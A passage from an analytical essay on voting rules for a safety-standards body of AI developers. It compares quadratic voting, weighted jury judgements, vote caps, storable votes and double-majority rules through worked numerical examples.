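With quadratic pricing, publishing the ballots after each vote is too early, because they reveal how many credits each member has left for the next one. The body could instead have members vote on a group of issues at once, with a fresh budget for each group, and then publish all the ballots. An emergency rule after an incident like those of July 2026 could not wait for the next group, so it would need its own budget. Members could not save those credits for anything else, so they would gain nothing by waiting to see how the others voted.

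## Small memberships and members with extreme stakes

Even if a body kept ballots secret and knew who owned each member, it would still lack the main guarantee behind quadratic voting. That guarantee depends on an additional vote having nearly the same chance of changing the outcome for almost all voters. Lalley and Weyl proved this for large groups of voters who know little about one another, whereas AI developers are few and know one another well.

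### What Lalley and Weyl proved

In Lalley and Weyl's model, N voters buy votes with money on one yes-or-no decision. A voter with value u gains u if the proposal passes and loses u if it fails, so changing the result is worth 2u to that voter. The values are independent draws from one probability distribution with a finite range. Each voter knows the distribution and their own value, but not the other voters' values.

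Lalley and Weyl measure inefficiency on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the group always chooses the option with the larger total value, 1 if it always chooses the other, and 0.5 if it decides by coin toss. They prove that when each voter buys the best number of votes given how the others behave, expected inefficiency tends to zero as the number of voters, N, grows. For mathematical convenience, they let the outcome shift gradually when the vote total is very close to zero, as if a narrow result might lead to a recount.

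How many votes people buy depends on the average of the distribution. If it is zero, gains and losses balance on average, and voters buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their values. The number falls with the fourth root of N, so in a group sixteen times as large each voter buys half as many. To see why, suppose that everyone buys β votes per unit of value. Chance differences between N voters typically move the total away from zero by an amount proportional to β√N, so the chance of a near tie is proportional to 1/(β√N). Voters choose β in proportion to that chance. Writing ∝ for "is proportional to",

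β ∝ 1/(β√N), so β² ∝ 1/√N and β ∝ 1/N^(1/4)

If the average value voters place on a proposal is above zero, a large group should almost always adopt it. Typical purchases now shrink much faster, in proportion to 1/N, so the vote total stays about the same however many voters there are. That total is roughly the most that the most strongly opposed voter would be willing to outbid. Many opponents would find it worthwhile to buy the result if the total were lower. If it were much higher, nobody could afford to overturn it, a tie would be almost impossible, and supporters would have no reason to buy votes.

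An opponent with the largest possible loss, L, would spend up to 2L credits, enough for √(2L) votes, to reverse the result. Lalley and Weyl call voters who do this extremists. Opponents with slightly smaller losses buy very few votes, because a large purchase that still falls short achieves nothing. In a group of N voters, the chance that any one voter is an extremist is of order 1/N². The chance that the group contains an extremist is therefore of order 1/N, so it roughly halves when a large group doubles in size. If the group does contain one, the extremist nearly always wins and the group makes the wrong decision.

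### Calculations for small groups

The theorems do not establish how large N has to be. A 2015 draft by Lalley and Weyl gives estimates that Weyl made with approximate methods. For the California referendum he also used to study collusion, with values adjusted to average zero, he estimated inefficiency at about 4.5 per cent with 101 voters and 0.0045 per cent with 100,001. Without the adjustment, the estimates are a little more than twice as high. More precise calculations for groups of moderate size gave figures a third to a half as large.

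The draft calls these estimates "essentially vacuous" for groups of fewer than about 50 voters. Weyl therefore directly computed how voters would behave in small groups under a variety of distributions, and found no case with inefficiency above 4 per cent. A group with 4 per cent inefficiency gets 92 per cent of the net value that perfect decisions would bring.

Bharat Chandar and Weyl reached a similar conclusion in *Quadratic Voting in Finite Populations* (2017). As Lalley and Weyl summarise it, quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percentage points of the possible value, whereas one-person-one-vote could lose nearly all of it.

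These figures suggest that a small membership is not a serious problem in itself. But the calculations still rely on the model's other assumptions, and they average over many groups, each with newly drawn values.

### Why developers do not fit the model

The model draws new members before each vote, and extremists do little harm in it because most groups don't contain one. A standards body with 3 to 20 members keeps the same members from one vote to the next. If A stands to lose far more than anyone else from every limit on capability, A is there each time such a limit comes up. The 1/N figure measures how often a group contains an extremist, not how often an extremist member wins the vote.

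Developers' values are not independent either. A rise in the price of testing, for example, would turn all the small developers against a strict standard at once. If 20 members split into two camps this way, their differences no longer cancel out, and the vote is more like one between two voters.

Weyl studies a related problem, in which voters are unsure which distribution their values come from. Someone who opposes a popular proposal takes their own opposition as a sign that others may oppose it too, so they expect a closer vote than supporters do and buy more votes. The side expected to lose therefore gets more votes than its total value justifies. Inefficiency never exceeded 5 per cent in Weyl's examples, but most of these involve large electorates, where one voter's purchase hardly affects the total.

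The assumption that values fall within a fixed range is another weak point. Some distributions, such as US incomes, have a long tail, with a few values far above the rest. According to the 2015 draft, inefficiency with such a tail probably falls only with the square root of N and remains at several per cent even with many thousands of voters. Among AI developers, a limit on capability might cost the leader much of its future revenue and a smaller company almost nothing.

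Finally, developers that have drafted a standard together can often predict one another's votes. A member that can do this can calculate how many votes it needs, so it no longer has to guess how likely its votes are to decide the outcome.

### One opponent and five supporters

Suppose six developers vote with money on a testing rule. One loses 10 if the rule passes and gains 10 if it fails. The other five each gain 3 if it passes and lose 3 if it fails. The body should adopt the rule because its supporters' combined gain of 15 exceeds its opponent's loss of 10.

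If every member estimates pivotality at 0.2, the opponent buys 2 votes and each supporter buys 0.6, so the rule passes by 3 votes to 2. But if the opponent expects 3 votes for the rule, it knows that 2 votes against won't change the result and that a third will. By spending 9 credits instead of 4, it can tie the vote, which defeats the rule and turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 10. It would pay up to 20 credits for that change, enough to buy √20, or about 4.47, votes.

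The five supporters could match 4.47 votes by casting 0.89 each, using only 0.80 credits apiece. Changing the result is worth 6 credits to each of them, but each would prefer the others to spend the credits.

| Votes bought by the supporters | Total | Credits the opponent needs to defeat the rule | Worth it to the opponent? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0.6 each | 3.0 | 9.0 | Yes |
| 0.9 each | 4.5 | 20.3 | No |
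| 0.9 each from four, none from the fifth | 3.6 | 13.0 | Yes |
| 1.2 each | 6.0 | 36.0 | No |
| 1.2 each from four, none from the fifth | 4.8 | 23.0 | No |

At 0.9 votes each, the supporters have just enough, so a member that drops out may defeat the rule and has a good reason to stay in. If they each buy 1.2 votes for safety, any one of them can drop out, save 1.44 credits and still get the rule. If two drop out, the remaining 3.6 votes are too few.

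A successful defence doesn't last, because once the opponent sees that it can't win, its best choice is to buy no votes. The supporters then need only a tiny number of votes and have spent nearly all their credits for no benefit. If they buy fewer next time, the opponent has enough credits to win again. When all six members know each other's values, any set of purchases leaves at least one of them wishing they had bought a different number of votes, so the result depends on who best guesses what the others will buy.

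A supporter that expects no help from the others would spend at most 6 credits, which buys 2.45 votes. If all five supporters expect no help, an opponent that is sure to cast 2.45 votes wins by spending 6 credits. Georgescu and colleagues describe an extreme version of this, in which a nearly indifferent voter who knows that someone else has very strong preferences casts no votes.

The supporters could solve the problem by agreeing on how many votes each will buy. Together they would be willing to spend 30 credits, which would buy 12.2 votes. But a strict ban on voting agreements, like the one in Posner and Weyl's plan for companies, would forbid this and so protect the opponent.

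Opponents can also combine their votes. If two members lose 5 each, instead of one losing 10, each would spend up to 10 credits, enough for 3.16 votes. Together they could cast 6.32, more than the single opponent could, although the total loss is the same. Weyl points out that in a large electorate, individuals extreme enough to overturn a result may be rare, but pairs who are extreme enough together may be quite common.

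A member with extreme stakes should sometimes win. If the opponent stood to lose 16, the body should reject the rule, and quadratic voting is meant to let a strongly affected minority win such votes. The problem in the six-member body is that the opponent weighs its whole loss, while each supporter weighs only a fifth of the supporters' combined gain.

### The cost of taking part

Lalley and Weyl's model also assumes that everyone votes. In *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, Kaplow and Kominers (2016) question this assumption for large elections. In their example, changing the result is worth $10,000 to a voter, and a single vote has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. Under one person, one vote, voting has an expected benefit of $0.01. Under quadratic voting, the same person would buy 0.005 votes for $0.000025, for an expected net gain of $0.000025.

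Even the cent is too little to explain why people go to the polls, so Kaplow and Kominers conclude that most people vote for social and psychological reasons, such as a sense of duty. People who vote out of duty might pay a dollar for one vote instead of the tiny fraction of a cent the theory predicts. If a modest share of the electorate did so, their votes would far outnumber those of people who follow the theory, and the result would be close to one person, one vote.

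Developers' votes are far more likely to matter, but companies still have to study a draft standard and agree on a position before they can vote. If B is the value of changing the result and p is the pivotality, Kaplow and Kominers' formula for the net benefit of voting is

p²B² / 4

In the six-member body, B is 6 for each supporter and 20 for the opponent. With p at 0.2, voting brings each supporter 0.36 credits and the opponent 4. If studying the rule takes effort equivalent to 0.5 credits per member, the opponent votes and all five supporters abstain. If each member instead had one vote and p were the same, voting would bring each supporter 1.2 credits, and all five would vote. Under quadratic voting, some supporters might return once they realised that few others were voting, since their votes would then be more likely to change the outcome.

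Kaplow and Kominers extend this reasoning to large electorates in which people vote only if the benefit outweighs the effort of voting, which varies at random. With one vote each, someone who cares twice as much is twice as likely to vote, so turnout already reflects how much people care. Under quadratic voting, that person is four times as likely to vote and buys twice as many votes, which makes eight times as many votes on average. Votes therefore rise with the cube of how much people care. If the same pattern held in the six-member body, the opponent would outvote the five supporters by about seven to one on average, because 10³ is 1,000 and five times 3³ is 135.

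Kaplow and Kominers consider this result interesting but not important in practice, since they think duty explains turnout better. Companies are more likely than citizens to weigh the effort of voting against the benefit, so the result may be more relevant to a standards body. It would matter mainly for routine decisions, such as accrediting an auditor, because when a rule could cost a developer billions of dollars, the cost of studying it is trivial.

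### A fixed budget as a cap

One way to address the problem of extremists is to replace money with a fixed budget of credits. If each of the six developers has 9 credits, the opponent can cast no more than 3 votes, however much it stands to lose, while the five supporters can together cast up to 15.

Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting on Four California Propositions*, provide some evidence that budgets can protect minorities without giving them control. They compared majority voting with quadratic voting and storable votes, using two samples of California residents and four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. Storable votes let voters save votes from one issue to use on another. Under both alternatives to majority voting, minorities sometimes won, total welfare rose and the benefits were less unequal.

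The cap works less well when credits depend on compute, because the largest member then has the highest cap. In the example body, A can cast up to 8 votes on one issue, and the other four need most of their credits to stop it.

Even with equal budgets, a member with no other interests can spend everything on one issue, and it gains more if it also sets the agenda. Suppose the opponent with 9 credits adds three issues on which it has no view but which are worth 9 each to every supporter. If the supporters divide their credits so that votes are in proportion to value, each casts only

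√9 × 3 / √(3² + 9² + 9² + 9²) ≈ 0.57

votes for the testing rule. Together they have 2.8 votes, and the opponent defeats the rule with 3. The supporters could still save it by taking credits from the other issues, but each would again prefer the others to do so.

### Saving credits and setting the agenda

Members can also gain an advantage by saving credits. Lalley and Weyl's assumption of many small issues rules this out, but a body of AI developers might accredit several auditors in a year and vote once on a limit that could reshape the industry.

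Suppose the example body gives out one credit per unit of compute each year. A saves all 64 of its credits for the vote on the limit, while each of the others has already spent half its budget on earlier decisions. Together the others can then cast 7.8 votes instead of 11, and A wins with 8. If unspent credits carry over, A can skip a year of voting and have 128 credits the next. That gives it 11.3 votes, enough to defeat the other four even if they put their entire budget for that year into one issue.

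If all members save their credits for the same vote, earlier decisions go to whoever votes on them. A member could then get an auditor accredited with a tenth of a vote, which uses a hundredth of a credit. Having credits expire at the end of each year prevents members from saving them across years, but not within a year.

Whoever controls the agenda can make saving much more effective. Suppose A wants to defeat the limit and can decide what comes to a vote before it. A proposes a flat membership fee that would hurt the four smaller members. Ballots are secret, so the others don't know whether A will spend anything on the fee, and to be safe they need more than 8 votes against it. If each spends the same share of its budget, casting 8 votes uses up 64/121, or 53 per cent, of their credits. The remaining credits buy

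√(121 − 64) = √57 ≈ 7.5 votes

A spends no credits on the fee, loses that vote and defeats the limit by 8 votes to 7.5. If the others guess that the fee is a decoy and save their credits for the limit, A can spend its credits on the fee instead, so the others can't fully protect themselves on both proposals.

This differs from the advantage of voting last, because A only has to choose which proposals come up and in what order, and does not need to see any ballots. Voting on both proposals on the same day wouldn't help, since the others would still have to divide one budget between the two.

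The body could discourage frivolous proposals by charging a member an eighth of its yearly credits for each proposal it makes. A would have 56 credits left after proposing the fee, enough for just under 7.5 votes, and the others could then defeat A on both issues. But A might persuade D to make the proposal instead, for half a credit. It would be safer for an independent chair to choose which proposals come to a vote and to publish the year's agenda before members spend any credits.

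## Votes on questions of fact

A chair who sets the agenda also has to consider whether each proposal turns on preferences or on facts. When developers vote on how to share the cost of joint tests, the vote adds up their preferences, and the best answer depends on what they want. A vote on whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon pools their judgements about something that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and even a unanimous vote may be wrong.

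Lalley and Weyl's proof covers only preferences, because it defines the right decision as the one with the larger total value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theory of pooled judgements applies only where one answer is correct regardless of how the group votes. That answer may be correct because of logical, empirical or moral facts, though philosophers dispute whether moral facts exist. What a model can do is clearly a question of fact, but how much danger is acceptable may not be.

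### The best weights for independent judges

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. Suppose each voter picks the correct one of two answers with the same probability q, independently of the others. If q is above one half, a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If q is 0.6, a majority vote among three people is right 65 per cent of the time, and among five people 68 per cent. If q is below one half, larger groups are less accurate.

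Equal votes can be a poor choice when some judges are better than others. Take three judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.324 + 0.216 + 0.216 + 0.036 = 0.792

The best judge alone is right 90 per cent of the time. A majority vote does worse because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the best one, and in those cases the best judge is right four times as often as they are.

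Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the weights that make a group most accurate. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone votes. A judge with accuracy q votes "safe" with probability q if the model is safe and 1 − q if it isn't, so a "safe" vote multiplies the odds of safety by q/(1 − q). An "unsafe" vote divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, and the group should choose the side with the larger total weight, where

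weight of a judge = ln(q / (1 − q))

A judge with an accuracy of 0.5 gets no weight, one with 0.6 gets 0.41, and one with 0.9 gets 2.20. If two judges have an accuracy of 0.6 and a third has 0.9, the two weaker judges have a combined weight of only 0.81, so the best judge should decide alone. *Are Two Better Than One* states that, for three members, majority rule beats rule by the expert if every pair of weights adds up to more than the remaining weight.

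Weaker judges can still be useful. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two judges are right 90 per cent of the time and three are right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7 per cent of the time, less often than one of the best judges alone. With the best weights the group reaches 92.7 per cent, because the two best judges decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

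A safety body would also have to account for one mistake being worse than the other. If releasing an unsafe model did nine times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the body should release a model only when the odds of safety were better than 9 to 1. A "safe" vote from the 0.9 judge brings the odds to exactly 9 to 1, so both 0.6 judges would also have to vote "safe". Shapley and Grofman handle such cases by keeping the weights and requiring a special majority.

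### What quadratic votes measure

Lalley and Weyl present quadratic voting as a remedy for democracies' failure to take account of "intensity of preference and knowledge". There is some basis for including knowledge. Suppose that the right answer is worth u to each of the three judges. A judge with accuracy q expects to gain

qu − (1 − q)u = (2q − 1)u

by swinging the decision to its own answer. If all three have the same pivotality, they buy votes in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.2. The best judge outvotes the others, and the group is right 90 per cent of the time.

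This works less well when one judge is nearly certain. As a judge's accuracy q approaches 1, the optimal weight grows without limit, but 2q − 1 never exceeds 1. Judges with accuracies of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.8 buy votes in the ratio 0.98 to 0.6 to 0.6, so the two weaker judges together can outvote the best. The group is then wrong 4.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the best judge alone.

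Judges also buy more votes when the answer matters more to them (a higher u), and u is unrelated to accuracy. If the answer matters three times as much to each 0.6 judge as to the 0.9 judge, the three buy votes in the ratio 0.6 to 0.6 to 0.8. Any two can then outvote the third, and the group's accuracy falls back to 79 per cent.

### Rising vote prices and the best-informed voter

In *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Management Science, 2025), Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas compare quadratic voting with linear voting, in which every vote has the same price. All voters in their model want the good option rather than the bad one, but they may be wrong about which is which. Everyone knows how accurate each voter is and how much each would gain from the good option. Voters buy whole votes, at 1 credit each under linear voting, and the organiser shares out the payments. In a tie, the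 group gets the bad option.

*Study of Nash Equilibria in Blockchain Voting Systems* (Benhaim, 2022) contains an earlier version of the model, which shows most simply why a rising price per vote can do harm. Everyone has to buy at least one vote. Suppose the good option is worth 20 credits to each of three judges, whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. If each buys one vote, the majority is right 79.2 per cent of the time. The best judge needs three votes to outvote the other two, which would raise the group's accuracy to 90 per cent. That gain of 10.8 percentage points is worth 0.108 × 20 = 2.16 credits to the best judge. The two extra votes cost 2 credits under linear voting and 8 under quadratic voting, so the best judge buys them only under linear voting.

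In the published version, voters may abstain. If the others do, the best judge can decide alone with one vote, which costs 1 credit under either rule. But a weaker judge might cast the only vote instead. The best judge would then need two votes to overrule it, which cost 2 credits under linear voting and 4 under quadratic voting. If the good option is worth 10 credits to each judge, overruling the weaker judge is worth (0.9 − 0.6) × 10 = 3 credits to the best judge, more than the linear cost but less than the quadratic cost.

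The table lists every equilibrium in this case, meaning every set of purchases that no judge would want to change alone. The best judge's votes come first.

| Votes bought | Chance of being right | Equilibrium under linear voting? | Equilibrium under quadratic voting? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 79% | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0 or 0, 0, 1 | 60% | No | Yes |

In another example from Benhaim and colleagues, the voters are more accurate (0.97, 0.95 and 0.88), with a gain of 125 credits each. The 0.95 voter can decide the vote alone under quadratic voting but not under linear voting. They prove that, for three voters with equal stakes, linear voting is never worse than quadratic voting. Neither rule can beat one vote per person unless the most accurate voter is more accurate than a simple majority, so neither helps when all three are equally accurate. With unequal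 stakes, the best rule depends on how both stakes and knowledge are distributed.

The result with abstention depends heavily on how ties are settled. Benhaim and colleagues argue that it still holds with a coin toss, but a condition in their appendix rules this out for two voters. With a coin toss, the best judge can match the weaker judge's single vote for 1 credit under either rule. In the example, this raises the group's accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent. That gain is worth 1.5 credits to the best judge, more than the vote's price, so the weaker judge no longer decides alone. The calculation in which everyone buys at least one vote gives the same result even with a coin toss.

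Linear voting does well here because all the voters want the same outcome, so a voter who buys control uses it for everyone's benefit. When interests conflict, a flat price per vote lets the member with the most to gain outvote the rest, so neither version makes linear voting a good choice for AI developers.

When voters share an aim, weaker judges can also abstain. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, finds that some less-informed voters do best to defer to better-informed ones by abstaining. If both 0.6 judges did so, the group would be right 90 per cent of the time with one vote each, and nobody would need to buy votes. Developers, however, might be less willing to defer to a competitor.

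### Compute as a stand-in for knowledge

A body could base its judges' weights on compute if the members with the most compute also knew the most about safety. The table shows how accurate the members of the example body would have to be for their votes to match the best weights, assuming D and E are right 60 per cent of the time.

| Member | Compute | Accuracy needed to justify square-root votes | Accuracy needed to justify proportional votes |
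|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 64 | 83.5% | 99.8% |
| B | 16 | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| C | 9 | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| D and E | 4 each | 60% | 60% |

The square-root figures are believable, while the proportional rule would require A to be almost always right. But no evidence links developers' compute to their accuracy in this way. A developer with more compute can run more tests and has probably seen more failures in large models, though it may still know little about a competitor's model.

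The nearest evidence concerns blockchain platforms that ask users to judge content or proposals and weight their answers by the tokens they hold. *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* (Tsoukalas and Falk, 2018) finds in a theoretical model that this weighting generally discourages truthful voting. In the model, accuracy also falls as truthful users' holdings become more unequal, which is a bad sign for a body as concentrated as the example one.

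Shapley and Grofman suggest measuring accuracy from past predictions or, where there is no record, asking experts to rate one another. Competing developers would have a reason to rate one another badly. Track records are better, but a safety body may make only a few such judgements a year, and a short record can make a judge look much more accurate than they are. A judge with an accuracy of 0.6 has about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least nine out of ten judgements right. The body also never learns whether a model it held back would have caused harm.

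Until it has good records, a body would do better to give qualified judges equal weight than to use compute. It should also check whether they rely on the same evidence. If every developer reads the same flawed test report, they may all make the same mistake. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent experts a panel is worth when it estimates a quantity:

equivalent number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

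If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, five experts are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than two. For yes-or-no votes, Shapley and Grofman recommend treating a group of closely linked judges as one judge. This would keep several developers from getting extra weight for repeating one report.

### The developer of the model under review

A model's developer usually knows more about it than any other member, because it has seen the training data, the internal tests and the failures. It also gains the most from a release. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* lists identical preferences among the assumptions behind the logarithmic weights, and a review of one member's product clearly breaks that assumption.

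Suppose that member A expects to earn 50 credits by releasing a model and would lose 30 if the model turned out to be unsafe. Even if A is 90 per cent sure that the model is unsafe, release is worth 50 − (0.9 × 30) = 23 credits to A. Under quadratic voting, A would buy votes for release while believing that the model was unsafe. The other members would be wrong to read those votes as confidence that the model is safe.

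A single weight can't correct for this bias. Suppose that A's private judgement is right 90 per cent of the time, but A votes "unsafe" in only a fifth of the cases where it believes the model is unsafe. It then votes "unsafe" on 18 per cent of unsafe models and 2 per cent of safe ones. Such a vote makes danger nine times as likely relative to safety, so it deserves the full weight of 2.20. A "safe" vote is much less informative, because A casts one for 98 per cent of safe models and 82 per cent of unsafe ones. It deserves a weight of

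ln(0.98 / 0.82) ≈ 0.18

which is less than half the weight of a judge with an accuracy of 0.6. If A always voted for release, its vote would deserve no weight at all.

The body needs A's evidence much more than its vote. It could require A to hand over its test results and answer questions, then exclude A from the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sharing evidence before a vote usually makes each voter's judgment more accurate, but also makes voters' mistakes more alike. The body would have to check A's evidence, since A could leave out its worst results.

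Excluding A does not remove every conflict of interest. Its competitors may gain from a delay, and those planning a similar model may want a lenient precedent. In a three-member body like the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, only two judges would remain, both competitors of A. Such questions should therefore go to assessors who gain nothing from either answer.

### Which decisions suit quadratic voting

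Most of the decisions facing a safety body contain some element of preference, but only a few are purely about preferences.

| Decision | Kind | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| How to share the cost of joint tests | Preference | Quadratic voting with equal credits |
| When a new standard takes effect | Mostly preference | Quadratic voting with equal credits |
| Whether a test reliably detects an ability | Fact | Independent judges, weighted by track record if it is good enough |
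| Whether a model passed, or an incident met the reporting rule | Fact | Assessors with no interest in the answer |
| Which auditor to accredit | Mixed | A check of competence, then a vote among qualified firms |
| Where to set a release threshold or a limit on capability | Mixed | A forecast of harm, then a vote on how much risk to accept |

*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) proposes a formal mechanism for mixed decisions. Participants first forecast a project's effects on the outside world, through bets or a prediction market. They then vote according to their own preferences, at a quadratic price. The mechanism is designed to choose the option with the highest sum of forecast effects and participants' own gains and losses.

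Suppose releasing a model is worth a combined 6 credits to the members, and an accident would do outsiders 100 credits' worth of harm. If the forecast chance of an accident is 10 per cent, the expected harm is 10 credits, so the body should hold the model back. At 5 per cent the expected harm is 5 credits, so the body should release it. This comparison includes the harm to outsiders even though they have no credits.

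The outcome now depends on the forecast, so a developer has a reason to distort it. Suppose the body relies on the developer's own forecast and deducts 100 credits times the square of its error, counting an accident as 1 and no accident as 0. A developer that believes the risk is 10 per cent but reports 5 per cent loses, on average, an extra 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 credits, which is very little if the release is worth several credits to it. Even that penalty applies only if the model is released, because otherwise the body cannot score the forecast. The body should therefore keep the developer and its competitors out of the forecasting, and let members vote with credits only on how much risk to accept.

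## Other ways to limit a dominant member

How much risk to accept is a question of preference, and several rules older than quadratic voting can stop the largest member from deciding it alone. These rules don't need a budget of credits, and some limit A more than square-root weighting does.

### Equal votes with a higher threshold

The simplest alternative gives each member one vote and requires more than a bare majority. If a proposal needs four of the five votes instead of three, C, D and E can no longer pass one without A or B. A still has no veto, because the other four can pass a proposal without it. But any two members can now block a proposal, even D and E, which together have only 8 per cent of the compute.

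Each member has 20 per cent of the power at either threshold, but the body acts much less often at the higher one. If every member voted by coin toss, 50 per cent of proposals would pass with a threshold of three, 19 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. When a proposal fails, things stay as they are, so a high threshold favours members that want no rule. If the proposal would limit capability, the member that wants no rule is probably A.

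### A cap on the largest share

A body can also base votes on compute but cap any one member's share. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review by the research organisation Forethought, describes such a cap at Intelsat, an international organisation that ran a satellite network. Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their use of the system, but from 1973 the United States could have no more than 40 per cent of the votes.

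In the example body, a 40 per cent cap cuts A's votes from 64 to 22, out of a new total of 55. A proposal needs 28 votes to pass. A can win with B, with C, or with D and E together. By the Banzhaf count, A is critical in 10 divisions, B and C in 6 each, and D and E in 2 each, so A has 38.5 per cent of the power.

Square-root weighting gives A 42.1 per cent of the votes, almost the same share as under the cap, but 63.6 per cent of the power. This is because it reduces the votes of the middle-sized members, B and C, as well as those of A, so A can win with the support of even the smallest member. The cap leaves B and C with all their votes, so they can outvote A with the help of either D or E.

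The cap also holds however much compute A adds, whereas under square-root weighting A takes control once it has more than 121 units. But the cap gives A a strong reason to hide affiliates. If A moved 20 units to an affiliate that the body failed to detect, the two together would have about 63 per cent of the votes. Members would also have to bargain over the level of the cap. A cap of 30 per cent would limit B too, giving A and B equal votes.

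### Basic votes plus weighted votes

The International Monetary Fund gives every member the same number of basic votes and distributes the rest according to quotas, which depend mainly on the size of a country's economy. Forethought puts the basic votes at about 5 per cent of the total. The quota formula also slightly compresses the differences between countries by raising each country's result to the power 0.95. Applied to the example body's compute, that power would cut A's share only from 66.0 to 63.8 per cent, while the square root (a power of 0.5) would cut it to 42.1 per cent.

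If the example body set aside 5 per cent of its votes as basic votes and based the rest on compute, A would still have 63.7 per cent and decide everything. It loses its majority only when basic votes make up more than about 35 per cent of the total. At 40 per cent, the shares are 47.6 per cent for A, 17.9 for B, 13.6 for C and 10.5 each for D and E. A can then win with any one partner and loses only if all four others oppose it, as under square-root weighting. However, A regains control at 77 units of compute, compared with 121 under that rule.

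### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005 for committees that make a series of decisions. Each member gets the same stock of votes and may cast any number of them on one decision. Unlike in quadratic voting, the tenth vote on a decision uses no more of the stock than the first.

Suppose the example body makes four decisions in a year, the last on a capability limit. A opposes the limit and has no interest in the other decisions, while the other members favour it and spread their votes evenly over all four. If each member has 4 storable votes, A casts all of its votes against the limit and ties with the others' combined 4, so the limit fails. If each member has 4 quadratic voting credits instead, A can cast only 2 votes against the limit, and it passes. Storable votes protect a member with one overriding concern more strongly than quadratic voting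 does, and so give it more power to obstruct.

Storable votes also remove one reason to collude. Under quadratic voting, D and E can increase their votes by 41 per cent if they trade support. Trading storable votes gives them no such increase, because 2 votes from each count the same as 4 from one.

Basing the stock of votes on compute would bring back A's dominance. A would have 64 votes and could guarantee a win on any one decision by casting just over 33 of them. With 64 quadratic credits, it can't guarantee even one win, because it can cast at most 8 votes and the others can cast 11.

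In laboratory experiments by Casella and her colleagues, participants often failed to cast the best number of votes. But they cast more when they cared more, and their total gains came close to the theoretical prediction, so members may not need to calculate very well for either system to work.

### A majority of members and of compute

A double majority rule counts each vote twice, once by member and once by compute, and a proposal must win both counts. In the example body, a proposal needs votes from at least three members that together have more than 48.5 of the 97 units of compute.

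B, C, D and E have 33 units between them, so A can block every proposal. But A needs two other members to pass one, so A and B cannot do it alone, even with 80 units. Any two others are enough, including D and E.

A is critical in 11 of the 16 ways the others can vote, namely those with at least two members in favour. Each of the others is critical in 3 of the 16 ways the rest can vote, when A and exactly one more member support the proposal. That gives A 47.8 per cent of the power and the others 13.0 per cent each.

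A is weaker by this measure than under square-root weighting, but the index treats the power to pass a rule and the power to block one as equally important. In a safety body, blocking power matters more, because a member with a veto can block every restriction on its own models. Under square-root weighting, the other four could at least overrule A.

The Council of the European Union prevents its three largest states from having a joint veto. Its usual rule for proposals from the European Commission requires support from 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, but a proposal that falls short only on population still passes unless at least four states oppose it. The example body could require at least two opponents to block a proposal that most members support. The other four could then overrule A if they all agreed, and A's share of the power would fall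 to 38.5 per cent.

For the real developers, the second count would change little. Any two founders of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI could still outvote the third. In the body of five large developers, the only change would be that Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI could no longer outvote OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Repairs for token voting

Designers of blockchain organisations have reached similar rules by different reasoning. Holders can defeat a square-root rule by splitting their tokens across accounts, so Bennett and colleagues recommend combining it with a separate test.

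One suggestion is to have two chambers, one with square-root votes and one with votes in proportion to tokens. An attacker who wins the square-root chamber by splitting still has to buy enough tokens to win the other. This is a good defence against an outsider with few tokens, but A already has 66 per cent of the votes in a proportional chamber. The extra chamber would only stop the other four members from overruling A. A could block any proposal alone and pass any proposal with one partner, and its share of the power would rise from 63.6 to 78.9 per cent.

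The other suggestion is an identity quorum, which requires a proposal to have both a majority of the square-root votes and the support of a minimum number of verified participants. With a minimum of three, A needs any two partners, and the other four can still pass a proposal without A. The same combinations win under the double majority if blocking a proposal requires at least two opponents.

Bennett and colleagues warn that verifying people on blockchains is difficult. Some systems use biometric scans, which invade privacy, and attackers can buy credentials from others. A governance body of AI developers avoids most of this difficulty if it counts companies under common control as one participant.

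| Rule | Support A needs to pass a proposal | Can A block alone? | A's share of power | Compute that gives A sole control |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| One vote each, three of five | Any two members | No | 20.0% | None |
| One vote each, four of five | Any three members | No | 20.0% | None |
| Square-root votes | Any one member | No | 63.6% | Over 121 |
| Votes by compute, 40% cap | B or C, or both D and E | No | 38.5% | None |
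| Votes by compute, 5% basic votes | None | Yes | 100% | Has it already |
| Votes by compute, 40% basic votes | Any one member | No | 63.6% | Over 77 |
| Majority of members and of compute | Any two members | Yes | 47.8% | None |
| Square-root and proportional chambers | Any one member | Yes | 78.9% | Over 121 |
| Square-root majority and three members | Any two members | No | 38.5% | None |

### How international organisations chose

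States have chosen between such rules for more than a century. According to Forethought, the earliest international organisations required unanimity because governments thought binding a state against its will would violate its sovereignty. Technical unions began to use majority votes in the nineteenth century. Their powers were narrow, and their delegates were often experts, who accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did.

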